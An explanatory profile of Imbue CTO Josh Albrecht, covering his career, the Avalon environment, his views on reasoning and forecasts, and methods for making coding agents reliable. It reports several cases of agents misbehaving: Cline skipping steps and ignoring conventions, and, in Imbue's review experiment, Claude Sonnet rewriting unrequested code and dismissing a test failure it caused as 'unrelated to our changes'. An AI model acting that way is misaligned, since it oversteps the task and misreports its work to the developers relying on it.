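# Josh Albrecht of Imbue on reasoning agents, AI progress and safety

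## Who is Josh Albrecht, and why did his company turn to reasoning agents?

Josh Albrecht is chief technology officer of Imbue, a San Francisco company that builds AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs or editing files. He and Kanjun Qiu, its chief executive, founded the company as Generally Intelligent and hosted a podcast of the same name for AI researchers. In interviews, papers and essays since 2021, he has discussed how machines might reason and how people can keep control of the resulting agents. The company first researched how neural networks learn without human help, then moved to simulated worlds, and by 2023 had turned to agents that plan and write code.

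### From games to recruiting software

Albrecht came to programming through video games. When he wanted a new computer in middle school, his father offered to pay for it if he first worked through a 1,000-page book on C++ programming. He did, and by high school he had a part-time job writing games. This story comes from *A new AI research lab* (2021), Imbue's notes on his interview with the podcast Machine Learning Engineered. He planned to study computational neuroscience at the University of Pittsburgh because he wanted to know how thinking works, but he disliked the field's approach and joined an AI professor instead. They published papers on machine translation and language interfaces.

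He doubted that anyone would use the tools or read the papers, so he went into startups. The first offered anonymous web browsing and attracted plenty of users but never became much of a business. The next, CloudFab, matched people who wanted 3D-printed parts with printer owners, and was eventually acquired. He was also lead data architect at Addepar, a wealth-management firm, according to Charlie You (2021) in *Starting an Independent AI Research Lab with Josh Albrecht from Generally Intelligent*.

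Albrecht met Qiu at a Berkeley conference in 2014, according to the Forbes reporters Konrad and Cai. They first tried to start a virtual-reality hardware company, without success. Their second venture, Sourceress, used machine learning to find candidates who were not looking for a job. Its staff asked hiring managers what they really wanted, then searched for suitable people using a separate model for each attribute. The company went through the startup programme Y Combinator in 2017 and reached millions of dollars in sales before growth slowed. The founders closed it in late 2020 and returned about $4 million to investors.

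Albrecht went into recruiting expecting machine learning to automate jobs, and came out thinking it was more about "augmenting people in the tasks they're actually doing". That idea recurs in almost everything he has said since.

### Why he went back to research

Albrecht started an AI company because self-supervised learning had begun to work. Most commercial machine learning had been supervised, meaning that people labelled thousands of examples with the right answer and a model learned to reproduce the labels. A self-supervised system learns patterns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Imbue CTO Josh Albrecht on Creating AI Agents*, a December 2023 interview, he dated his change of mind to about 2019. By then he could see the method working for images, audio and text, and how to combine them into "much bigger,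 much more capable systems". Qiu gives 2021 as the company's founding year in the summary of an essay on Imbue's site.

The podcast started slightly earlier, in December 2020. In *Generally Intelligent #0*, Albrecht and Qiu (2020) said they had learned a lot from informal talks with researchers about hunches and failed experiments, and thought it was a shame that so few people heard these conversations. Their first guest, in *Kelvin Guu, Google AI* (2020), worked on large language models, which are neural networks that are trained to predict text and can then answer questions and write code. By March 2024 the show had reached *Episode 34* (2024), with the political philosopher Seth Lazar.

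In the 2021 interview, Albrecht defined general intelligence in practical terms, as the ability to handle a broader range of tasks without an engineer adjusting the system for each one. He was initially sceptical of neural networks but changed his mind as evidence grew that they could generalise. He also thought most of the problem lay in abilities more basic than language. He argued that other primates have brains almost identical to ours, yet their language is much more limited and they do very little symbolic reasoning, so intelligence is "99% there in the monkey brain". He thought neural networks could approximate huge parts of the neocortex.

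That is a loose argument, since no one can tell from similar anatomy how hard the last one percent is to build. But it fits the young lab's early projects, which dealt with things a monkey can do, such as keeping track of an object that has gone out of sight, making sense of a scene, or learning how gravity behaves.

### Avalon and the door

A system that learns from raw experience has to learn the right things. In 2021, Albrecht complained that curated image collections contain no pictures of blank walls, although they are most of what anyone sees. Without guidance, a system might spend all its time learning the pattern of the wall. People have built-in biases towards what matters, such as finding food and staying alive. Albrecht looked for something similar in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and rewards it for success.

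He thought the field lacked tests that rewarded curiosity and exploration, and that Atari games, a common choice, mostly punished them. So the company built *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), a 3D survival game designed to measure how well an agent generalises to worlds and tasks it did not meet in training. The agent sees through a low-resolution camera and controls a head, a body and two hands. Its reward at each moment is the change in its store of energy. Only eating adds energy, while falls and predators reduce it.

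All 20 tasks have the same rules and reward. Only the landscape differs, and a program generates a new one each time. In the climbing task, an agent can reach the food only by climbing, and in the bridge task, a chasm blocks the way to it. Sixteen tasks each exercise one basic skill, and the other four combine several skills in sequence.

Speed mattered because learning by trial and error takes many attempts. Avalon ran at about 7,000 steps per second, while MineRL and Malmo, two research environments based on Minecraft, ran at fewer than 50. At those rates, simulating the paper's longest training run of 500 million steps would take about 20 hours in Avalon and almost four months in the others.

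For comparison, 32 volunteers played the 1,000 test worlds in virtual reality. In the scores below, 1 is the human average and 0 is the score of an agent acting at random. All the agents trained only on the 16 basic tasks, and each row is for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Algorithm and training steps | Eat | Open doors | 16 basic tasks | 4 combined tasks | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
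| PPO, 50 million | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| DreamerV2, 50 million | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| IMPALA, 50 million | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The agents could usually grab food that lay next to them. They could barely do tasks that required several skills in a row, and ten times as much training helped little. Some learning transferred between tasks, since agents partly mastered climbing and avoiding predators when they trained on many tasks together, but not when they trained on either task alone.

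The doors struck Albrecht most. He and his colleagues had noticed that agents jumped while holding the latch instead of lifting it, "reliably opening doors without necessarily understanding doors". In the 2023 interview he described an agent bouncing beside a door and jiggling things until it opened, then finding faster ways to open it. A person turns the handle because they know how the mechanism works.

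He also remembered the agents as fairly good at this, even with complicated locks, but their published scores were roughly a tenth of human performance. The paper gives the observation one sentence and doesn't report how often it happened. The observation shows that an agent can succeed in a way nobody would call understanding, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning cannot lead to understanding.

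### From trial and error to planning

Albrecht argued more broadly that people do most difficult things by planning and anticipating, without this kind of learning. "You don't try getting a PhD 10,000 times," he said, and then do more of whatever worked the one time you succeeded.

Another result from Avalon supports him better than the door example does. Agents that trained on worlds of random difficulty scored zero on practically every task. In most of those worlds, an agent acting at random never reached any food, so training had no successes to reinforce. Agents made progress only when the researchers started them on easy worlds and raised the difficulty after each success. An agent learning to complete a doctorate would face the same problem on a far larger scale, and nobody can supply thousands of slightly easier versions for it to practise on.

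After submitting the paper, the team began adding language and multiple agents to Avalon. They realised they could put a web browser, or almost any other computer task, inside the game. Albrecht said agents could do much harder tasks once they had plans or higher-level actions to work with, though he gave no figures. The company therefore moved to coding, reasoning and work in a browser or on a desktop, where planning matters most. This also shifted its focus from abilities people share with monkeys to those he had said monkeys mostly lack.

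He still thought reinforcement learning suited low-level behaviour, such as working out which button to click, and called the two techniques complementary. His case is also limited, because Avalon's agents started with no knowledge of language or the world. We can learn little from their failures about what trial and error can add to a model already trained on a vast amount of text.

Code attracted Albrecht because he thought writing it could make agents better, as well as help programmers. He cited two projects from Nvidia researcher Jim Fan's group as examples. In Eureka, a language model writes the reward function that trains a robot hand, and in Voyager, it writes small reusable programs for playing Minecraft. He expected most new code to end up inside agents, where it would help them improve their own instructions or break up problems. Imbue also argued in its 2023 funding announcement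 that code is convenient for measuring whether reasoning has improved, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

### Two other lines of research

CARBS, short for Cost-Aware Pareto Region Bayesian Search, is a program that chooses settings for training a neural network, such as its size and how fast it learns, which researchers often adjust by hand. Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues, including Albrecht, described it in *Tune As You Scale* (2023). The program tracks the best result so far for each amount of computing, generates variations close to those settings, and uses a statistical model to pick the ones most likely to beat the best known result for the same amount of computing. On ProcGen, a set of 16 video-game tasks, tuning raised the score of the learning algorithm PPO from 0.79 to 0.92 of the maximum for the same 12 hours of training, although finding the settings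 took nine days on each task. With 340 fairly small training runs, the team also reproduced DeepMind's Chinchilla result, that the best model size and the best amount of training text both grow with the square root of the computing budget.

Albrecht recalled that *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023), another paper he co-wrote, started with an intern who wondered why a training curve had notches in it. The paper solves the mathematics for a simplified version of a method that teaches a network to describe two altered copies of one image with similar numbers. If the network's weights start out very small, it learns this description one dimension at a time. The wait before each new dimension is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the matching pattern in the data, so the network learns strong patterns first, with plateaus in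 between. The team then saw the same steps in full-sized image networks under three training methods, most clearly when the starting weights were small. As with the doors, the system did its task in a way no person would. Albrecht called the features "kind of dumb", meaning that they were colour, brightness or contrast and not what the picture shows.

### The 2023 funding and his role since

On 7 September 2023, the company announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation above $1 billion and was renaming itself Imbue, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini. The new name referred to "imbuing computers with intelligence and human values". The Astera Institute, cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb's nonprofit, led the round, and Nvidia took part. A private demonstration had won McCaleb over. Albrecht later said the system demonstrated automatically split questions into smaller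 ones and reassembled the answers.

Imbue also had access to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Albrecht that December, calculated that they would cost about $300 million at retail prices, more than Imbue's whole funding round. Albrecht explained that Voltage Park, a new computing provider, had bought the chips, and that Imbue would use them for only part of their working life. He planned to train models smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest and look for gains elsewhere.

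At the time, Imbue had 27 staff and no product. Several investors told Konrad and Cai anonymously that they doubted the team had the credentials to run a serious AI lab. In reply, the founders pointed to employees with backgrounds in AI research, neuroscience and plasma physics. Albrecht told the same reporters that agents like Imbue's would probably take more than a few months but less than a decade to reach the mainstream. The funding announcement described the company's coding agents, which write, run and change software, as internal tools that it did not intend to turn into products.

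That changed. In Imbue's *Bitter lessons we learned from building an open-source coding agent*, written in November 2026, a colleague of Albrecht's recalls that the two of them built the first coding prototype. It eventually led to Sculptor, a public workspace for running several coding agents at once. Albrecht was still chief technology officer when the post appeared. In January 2026 he had published an essay on reorganising the company. According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Josh Albrecht*, he wrote about how pressure around Sculptor led to rigid roadmaps and burnout, and argued for smaller projects with more autonomy. A second essay, "Personal Computing 2.0", followed on 1 October. That autumn he and Qiu also hosted *Reimagine Your Digital Life*, a San Francisco workshop on software that people can reshape for themselves. According to the invitation, Imbue's current aim is an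 open ecosystem of agents that their users can "understand, modify, and verify".

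## What does he mean by reasoning, and what progress did he predict?

In December 2023, Nathan Labenz asked Albrecht on The Cognitive Revolution how far reasoning can be separated from knowledge. Albrecht said he would treat reasoning as a collection of skills and rules of thumb for "transforming information", and knowledge as that information, so a system without knowledge has nothing to transform. He added that knowing the population of Tunisia is quite different from knowing how to swing a golf club, and that researchers still lacked good terms for these distinctions.

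His example was an internal experiment with very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Imbue trained them on logic puzzles like the ones children do at school. For example, Billy, Sally and Jenny each have one of three objects, which are red, blue and green. If Sally has the blue one and Billy doesn't have the red one, then Billy has the green one and Jenny has the red one. He said even "ridiculously small" networks did well on these puzzles but were "trash at everything else", though he gave no scores.

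His definition is loose enough to include a calculator, but it replaces the vague question of whether a model can reason with questions researchers can test, such as which skills it has and whether each still works on unfamiliar problems. Albrecht guessed that much of GPT-4's apparent skill came from good data, including coding conversations that OpenAI had paid people to write. In the earlier interview *Human-level AI and AI Agents with Josh Albrecht, CTO of Generally Intelligent*, he suggested that models might have learned step-by-step thinking from transcripts of gamers on Twitch.

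By May 2024, he was also using "reasoning" in a more demanding sense. In Practical AI's *Full-stack approach for effective AI agents*, he connected it with a system's ability to check whether its own output is correct and useful.

### Right answers from the wrong picture of the world

Labenz raised OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that a model trained to predict the next word learns a representation of the world that produced the text. Albrecht agreed that it learns a representation, but said many are possible and most of those inside transformers don't match reality. Physicists can explain a lot with a few quantities, such as mass and velocity, but Anthropic's researchers found that a language model had features such as "this looks like Hebrew" and "the word 'the' in a mathematical context". Albrecht thought models could use odd features like these to do most of the tasks people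 normally give them, without knowing anything about the world.

A tester has to ask something odd to expose the difference. In the programming language Python, `print` displays a value and `len` gives the length of a list. One line of code can swap the two names, so that `print` gives the length. Albrecht said a language model would be "absolutely garbage" at handling this, while a person would find it strange but work it out.

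The experiment matches one by Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. They put a swap at the top of a program and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two continuations, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it. The models nearly always assigned a higher probability to the wrong one, and some became more confident in the mistake as they got larger.

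This supports Albrecht, but a model may assign a higher probability to the ordinary line of code, because programmers almost never swap these names, and still be able to make the swap when asked. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that ability in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, using altered versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9 and a Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and other models did much worse than on the normal versions but usually better than chance, so they had learned part of the general skill and relied on familiarity for the rest.

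### Can a transformer add?

Albrecht's second example was addition. He said transformers at best learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. He said this means they provably cannot extend what they learn to longer numbers the way people can. He described a paper by a friend who had fixed the problem by adding markers to the numbers.

The paper is evidently *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* by Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023). To add 54 and 37, a network has to match the 5 with the 3 and the 4 with the 7. In a plain string of digits, the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers, so a rule that works for short sums can fail for long ones. Zhou and her colleagues put the same letter in front of both digits in each matching pair, roughly "a5 b4 + a3 b7". The network could then look for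 the letter instead of counting positions, and it handled longer sums than those it was trained on.

"Provably" is too strong, because the paper offers a conjecture supported by experiments. The conjecture is that transformers tend to handle longer inputs when a short program, written in operations natural to a transformer, solves the task at every length. Albrecht's own example also contradicts a general limit, since the network with markers is still a transformer.

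The clock comparison has a similar problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer used trigonometry to add, but they had trained it on addition modulo 113, for which clock arithmetic is correct.

Later work supports part of what he said. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like turning a clock hand, so the peculiar method occurs in models that learned from ordinary text. But in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its place in the number, and a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Albrecht was right that the arrangement of the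 data can decide which method a network learns, but wrong to describe the failure as a property of transformers.

### The song with two authors

Better representations would take years, so Albrecht looked for ways to get more out of the models he had. One was task decomposition, which means automatically splitting questions into parts. Imbue had demonstrated this on certain types of questions from academic datasets before its 2023 fundraise.

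One dataset was Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), from researchers at Facebook. Each item has a short passage and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or impossible to judge from the passage. People wrote the statements to fool language models.

In Albrecht's example, the passage says that X and Y wrote a song, and the statement says that X alone wrote it. The model has the information it needs but answers "true", apparently because X's name appears beside the song and nothing makes it use Y's. Imbue's system would first ask for everyone who wrote the song and get "X and Y". It could then compare that answer with "X alone" and find that the statement is false.

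He compared this with chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Decomposition gives the designer more control, because the system can generate its own questions, identify which answers are uncertain and explore those further. The demonstration used Imbue's own models, open models and commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 wasn't always the best choice, since some steps needed a fast model or many copies running at once.

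Albrecht said the method did "much, much better" on ANLI, but Imbue never wrote up the result, so outsiders can't tell how much better it was or what resources it needed. He noted that other researchers later published similar techniques, including tree of thought, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning. The example also depends on its wording. If the statement were just "X wrote the song", many people would call it true of a co-writer. Albrecht later told Practical AI that most failures in Imbue's evaluations came from vague questions and instructions rather than basic mistakes by the model.

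### Smaller models that work for longer

Decomposition is one way to use inference-time compute, the computation a trained model does to produce an answer. Another is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Albrecht thought agents were well suited to both. An agent working overnight has time for the extra computation, whereas someone using a chatbot won't wait long for a slightly better reply.

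In GPT-4's technical report, OpenAI had plotted prediction error against training computation, and Albrecht noticed that a model trained with a hundredth of the computation performed only slightly worse. He would rather spend $10 million than $1 billion on a training run and make up the missing few percent in other ways. At the time he thought Imbue could train a model with about 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, in 45 days on 4,000 H100 chips. He also said that Imbue's fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama, which were trained further on examples of particular kinds of task, beat GPT-4 on many tasks, though he didn't say which.

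The model Imbue described in June 2024 was smaller, with 70 billion parameters. According to Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* (2024), about a dozen staff did the work. They first trained thousands of smaller models with CARBS, the company's tuning program, to predict which settings would suit the large one. The full run then worked on the first attempt. Imbue trained the model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it on multiple-choice reasoning tests.

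On those tests it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and came close to a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, which had been trained on more than seven times as much text. The comparison with Llama is more informative because both models had the same number of parameters and both had been fine-tuned for the tests. GPT-4o had not been, and Imbue also had it answer without chain of thought, to match its own model. Imbue acknowledged that GPT-4o could do better than this.

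The result therefore supports half of the bet, since it suggests that a small team can do well on a chosen set of tasks with much less training data. It is not evidence about inference-time compute, because none of the models could reason before answering.

Imbue had also removed ambiguous, unanswerable and mislabelled questions from 11 public datasets. Such questions distort scores, as Imbue's *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* explains. Both open and commercial models reached nearly 100% on some of the cleaned sets, which means bad questions caused some of what had looked like a shortage of reasoning.

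Others soon tested the remaining half. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that thinks at length before it answers. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, while o1 solved 74%. When OpenAI asked o1 each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the method Albrecht had described, o1's score rose to 83%.

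Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared giving a model more thinking time with making it larger in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. For the same total computation, a small model with extra thinking time could beat one 14 times its size, provided the small model already had some success on that kind of problem. The larger model did better on the hardest problems.

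Albrecht saw the value of inference-time compute early, but he was less accurate about how models would learn to reason. He had contrasted planning with reinforcement learning, which he saw as suited mainly to low-level behaviour, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason through problems.

### Why 80% isn't enough

In 2023, Albrecht and his colleagues interviewed founders of many agent companies about their difficulties. The founders usually said they had built a first version quickly and it gave the right result perhaps 60% or 70% of the time, which was impressive but not reliable enough for a product. Getting from 80% to 99.99% took far more work.

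Agents need a high success rate on each action because they act many times in a row. Albrecht observed that a system that is right 80% of the time is fairly likely to fail somewhere in ten actions, and that long tasks need 99% or 99.9%. If every action must succeed, the chance of getting through ten at 80% is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

| Success rate per step | Ten steps all succeed | A hundred steps all succeed |
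|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Albrecht said AI agents lacked the common sense to be cautious, as animals are. He compared agents with a dog, which survives more than 90% of its road crossings. At a 90% survival rate, a dog that crossed twice a day would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five days.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them. If a model's errors all come from misunderstanding the task, it might get all ten steps right in 80% of runs and all ten wrong in the rest. The success rate would then be 80% for the whole run as well as for each step.

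Correcting mistakes changes the result even more. If an agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, again with an 80% chance of success, each step succeeds 96% of the time and ten in a row succeed 66% of the time instead of 11%. A second retry raises the ten-step figure to 92%. But if the agent notices only half of its failures and gets one retry, it completes just 28% of runs. It also can't try again after some mistakes, such as emptying a user's bank account, which was Albrecht's example. An agent that can test its work and undo its mistakes could therefore manage long tasks with a much less accurate model than the table suggests.

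### Long tasks, by the end of 2025

Albrecht said in December 2023 that systems would become much better at long tasks over the next year or two, and for software he was right. The research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated this length at about five minutes for GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was two hours and 17 minutes.

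But a 50% success rate is far below 99%. Kwa and colleagues also found that the tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those it could complete half the time.

Agents did much worse at other kinds of work in that period. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), published that October, measured how often agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so 2.5% of the time. The same month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents could not yet do an employee's job because "they just don't work", and that fixing them would take about a decade. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that agents able to replace people weren't coming in 2025, but said that good coding agents had already arrived.

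Karpathy changed his mind two months later and called agents "alien tools", as Robert Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026). Albrecht's forecast therefore came true for software by its deadline, but not yet for freelance work in general. Even in July 2026, Wiblin thought the evidence of acceleration was less decisive than it looked, partly because models still struggled with messy real-world tasks.

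### World models and new ideas

Albrecht expected better world models to take longer, possibly more than a year. He thought training on pictures would help and video would help more, especially first-person video with good descriptions, because it would be hard to fit so much varied data with an inaccurate model of the world.

He set no deadline, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong, and the evidence so far is mixed. Li and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Emergent World Representations*, that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board. But in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths well without learning Newton's law of gravity. When the researchers adapted it to predict forces, it produced a nonsensical law. This closely matches Albrecht's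 point about mass and velocity. Both experiments used small, specialised networks, so neither shows what the leading models of 2026 have learned.

Labenz also asked about "eureka moments", when a model works out something that experts don't know. Albrecht thought new ideas would come "pretty soon" as models got better at reasoning and acting, rather than from a separate breakthrough. He saw the patterns AI had found in proteins as an early example.

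AI systems have since produced new ideas. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so the result supports Albrecht's view that discovery would not need a separate kind of model, although the search and scoring around Gemini were purpose-built.

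Whether such discoveries arrived gradually depends on how they are measured. Albrecht liked *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer and colleagues argue that sudden jumps in ability often come from all-or-nothing scoring. The table above shows how. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to score a point. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 99%, its score jumps from 11% to 90%. One bad step also ruins a proof, so steady improvement in a model's reasoning could look sudden.

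### His date for AGI

In February 2021, Albrecht put the chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in the next 10-20 years" (taken literally, between 2031 and 2041) at 60–70%, according to the host's notes republished by Imbue. He defined AGI as the point when AI can do 90% of the economically valuable tasks people did then, for less than a million dollars of engineering.

He returned to the subject in *Human-level AI and AI Agents with Josh Albrecht, CTO of Generally Intelligent*, before the company changed its name in 2023. He preferred the term "human-level AI" and proposed recognising it through a set of tests of language, vision, reasoning and decision-making. He thought there were basic limits on how fast anyone could develop AI, but that these might loosen over ten years as processors improved. The show notes give no new date.

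The 2021 estimate now looks cautious. In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person over two hours, more than five years before the period he predicted begins. But those tasks are mostly in software, while his definition covers the whole economy.

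## How does he think coding agents can be made reliable?

Albrecht thinks coding agents can be made more reliable by checking their work early and often. Code suits this approach because an agent can run what it has written and see whether it works.

He set out the method in *Beyond the Prototype* (2025), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair that June, with examples from Sculptor, Imbue's coding environment. When a coding agent reports that it has added 59 lines, for example, the developer can either read them all or merge them into the main program without checking them. Albrecht instead wanted automatic tools and a second AI system to look for specific problems, such as a secret access key left in the code, as soon as a line changes. Most teams wait until someone submits a pull request (a finished set of changes for colleagues to review), when mistakes are harder to fix.

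### Before the agent writes any code

An invented example (not Albrecht's) illustrates the steps. An online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a developer gives the job to a coding agent.

The agent starts by researching what already exists. It finds that the shop's program has a function for totalling an order, so it doesn't write another. Then it makes a plan. When the shop's developer reads the plan, she realises nobody has decided whether the $50 counts before or after vouchers. Albrecht demonstrated planning with a Scrabble solver. He changed the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, to forbid any code until there was a plan, then changed it again to allow code. He thought this steered the agent more strongly than a request in the chat.

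She writes the decision into a specification, which says that the total is counted after vouchers and that exactly $50 qualifies. Albrecht said he used to avoid writing specifications because keeping them up to date was annoying. But agents often don't have access to the emails and Slack messages in which people make such decisions, and might not be able to turn those decisions into code even if they did. Sculptor therefore checked for documents that no longer matched the code and for requirements that contradicted each other.

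The last preparation is a strict style guide. In its own guide, Imbue encourages staff and agents to use data that doesn't change after a program creates it. This prevents race conditions, which are bugs caused by two parts of a program using the same data at the same time. The shop's guide might include a rule that a function for calculating a price must never alter the order.

An agent can still ignore a rule it has read. The research group Columbia DAPLab (2026) examined the coding agent Cline and found that it skipped steps, ignored conventions and made wrong assumptions. The group recommends software that extracts the rules from a user's instructions and enforces them. Its evidence comes from one tool, but Albrecht also expected prevention to fail some of the time, and he spent most of his talk on what to do when it does.

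### Finding the mistakes

Once the agent has written the delivery code, the checks begin with linters, which are programs that scan code for likely errors without running it. Developers find their many small warnings tedious, but agents are good at fixing them. Most established programs already have warnings. When Albrecht asked his audience who had none, he counted two people. Sculptor therefore compared the warnings before and after an agent's work. If the shop's program had 40 old warnings and the agent added one, Sculptor would fix only the new one.

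The next step is testing, which means running part of a program and comparing the result with the expected one. Albrecht suggested generating hundreds or thousands of unusual inputs, running the program on them and asking a language model whether any of the results look weird. In the shop example, one test basket contains $55 of goods and a $10 voucher, and the program gives it free delivery. The customer is paying only $45, so the agent's code must have compared the $50 limit with the total before the voucher. The developer can use this basket as a test that reproduces the bug.

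Testing is safest when calculations are kept separate from anything that affects the outside world. Albrecht warned against testing with a live Gmail account, where one mistake could delete all your email. He preferred to run tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without access to passwords.

He put more weight on integration tests, which check what a user would see. The shop's developer describes them in ordinary language, saying, for example, that the delivery charge disappears when a customer adds an item that brings the order to $50 and comes back when they remove it. Albrecht said AI systems "almost always get this right" when they turn such descriptions into tests, though he gave no figures.

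Finally, a second model compares the change with the request, the specification and the style guide, and looks for untested behaviour. In another talk published by AI Engineer (2025), a speaker described a reviewer of this kind that found real bugs but also suggested making code do what it already did, which made people trust its good suggestions less.

### Why throw away tests that pass?

Albrecht said that if the code is already correct, a developer can ask for a lot of tests, throw out the ones that fail and keep the rest. The remaining tests protect the program from unwanted changes later.

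This is dangerous if the code isn't correct. In the shop's first version, a test checking that the customer with the voucher paid for delivery would have failed, so the agent would have thrown it out, even though it was the only test that had found the bug.

He would also discard many of the tests that pass. People used to keep tests because writing them took so much effort, but a model can now write a new set. Old tests can also confuse an agent that is deliberately changing the program. Suppose 80 of the shop's generated tests include its $5 delivery charge. When the shop raises the charge to $6, all 80 fail, and an agent might conclude that it has broken something and restore the old price. The developer would do better to keep only the voucher test, a test for exactly $50 and the two integration tests.

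However, new tests generated from the current code can encode a recent mistake as correct behaviour. Someone still has to decide which behaviour matters before deleting the rest.

### Is fixing the easy part?

Albrecht said little about repairs because he had found them easier than people would expect. He quoted the saying "A problem well stated is half solved." In the shop, the agent moves the comparison after the voucher and reruns the tests, which pass, and the developer merges the change. For harder problems, he suggested trying a hundred times with a different agent and using any attempt that succeeds.

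How well Albrecht's strategy works depends on how reliably the tests separate correct fixes from wrong ones. Suppose an agent fixes a hard bug correctly in 1% of attempts, and 2% of its wrong fixes also pass the tests. In 10,000 attempts, 100 correct fixes and 198 wrong ones would pass, so about two-thirds of the passing fixes would be wrong. Better tests would improve that ratio, but more attempts wouldn't. If the agent could fix the bug half the time, only about 2% of the passing fixes would be wrong, so the strategy works well for easier bugs.

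Imbue's own research also suggests that repair is riskier than he thought. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment on programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, in which one agent wrote a solution, a reviewer commented on it, and another agent acted on the comments. On average, review and repair made no statistically significant difference to the score. Some repairs improved the code in ways the benchmark didn't measure, such as stopping a program from repeating its setup every time someone asked for its version number.

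In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus correctly fixed a colour bug in a web browser, and the reviewer only asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes". Albrecht's before-and-after comparison would have caught this if it covered tests as well as linter warnings, because the test had passed before Sonnet's changes.

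Sonnet also changed far more code when it received the reviewer's full reasoning than when it received a summary:

| Model making repairs | Review comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

Describing a problem in more detail can make the repair worse. On one task, the code passed 16 of 17 tests before the repair. Given a summary of the comments, Sonnet changed four lines and the code still passed 16. Given the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files and the code passed only 8. Telling Sonnet it could skip repairs it wasn't confident about eliminated the worst failures.

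Imbue also reviewed 15 solutions that already passed every test. The reviewer found issues in eight, and the repairs broke one. These numbers are small and come from two software projects, but Imbue was partly testing its own review tool, Vet, and had little to gain from publishing an unflattering result.

### Crafty, Blackberry and Sculptor

Imbue built and abandoned two coding tools before Sculptor. An unnamed engineer who worked on them with Albrecht describes this in Imbue's November 2026 post.

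The first, Crafty, dates from the early days of GPT-4. It sent the model several requests at once and got back proposed code changes. Albrecht and the engineer built scaffolding, software that makes up for a model's weaknesses, to help it with simple jobs such as fixing linter warnings. Soon models could do those jobs unaided, which made the scaffolding useless. The engineer calls this the bitter lesson, after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation beat built-in human knowledge.

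Blackberry was much more complicated. Developers normally save their work as a series of commits, each with a short description of what changed. In Blackberry, they wrote the descriptions first, as a nested list, and the system then wrote the code. If someone changed an early commit, the later ones adjusted to match. Albrecht and five colleagues built the first version in a week. The company later threw it all away because models had become good at writing their own plans, other developers didn't plan their work in commits, and users had got used to chatting with AI.

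Sculptor puts each agent in a container, a sealed-off environment where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer. A developer can copy one agent's work into their usual editor to try it, an idea kept from Blackberry.

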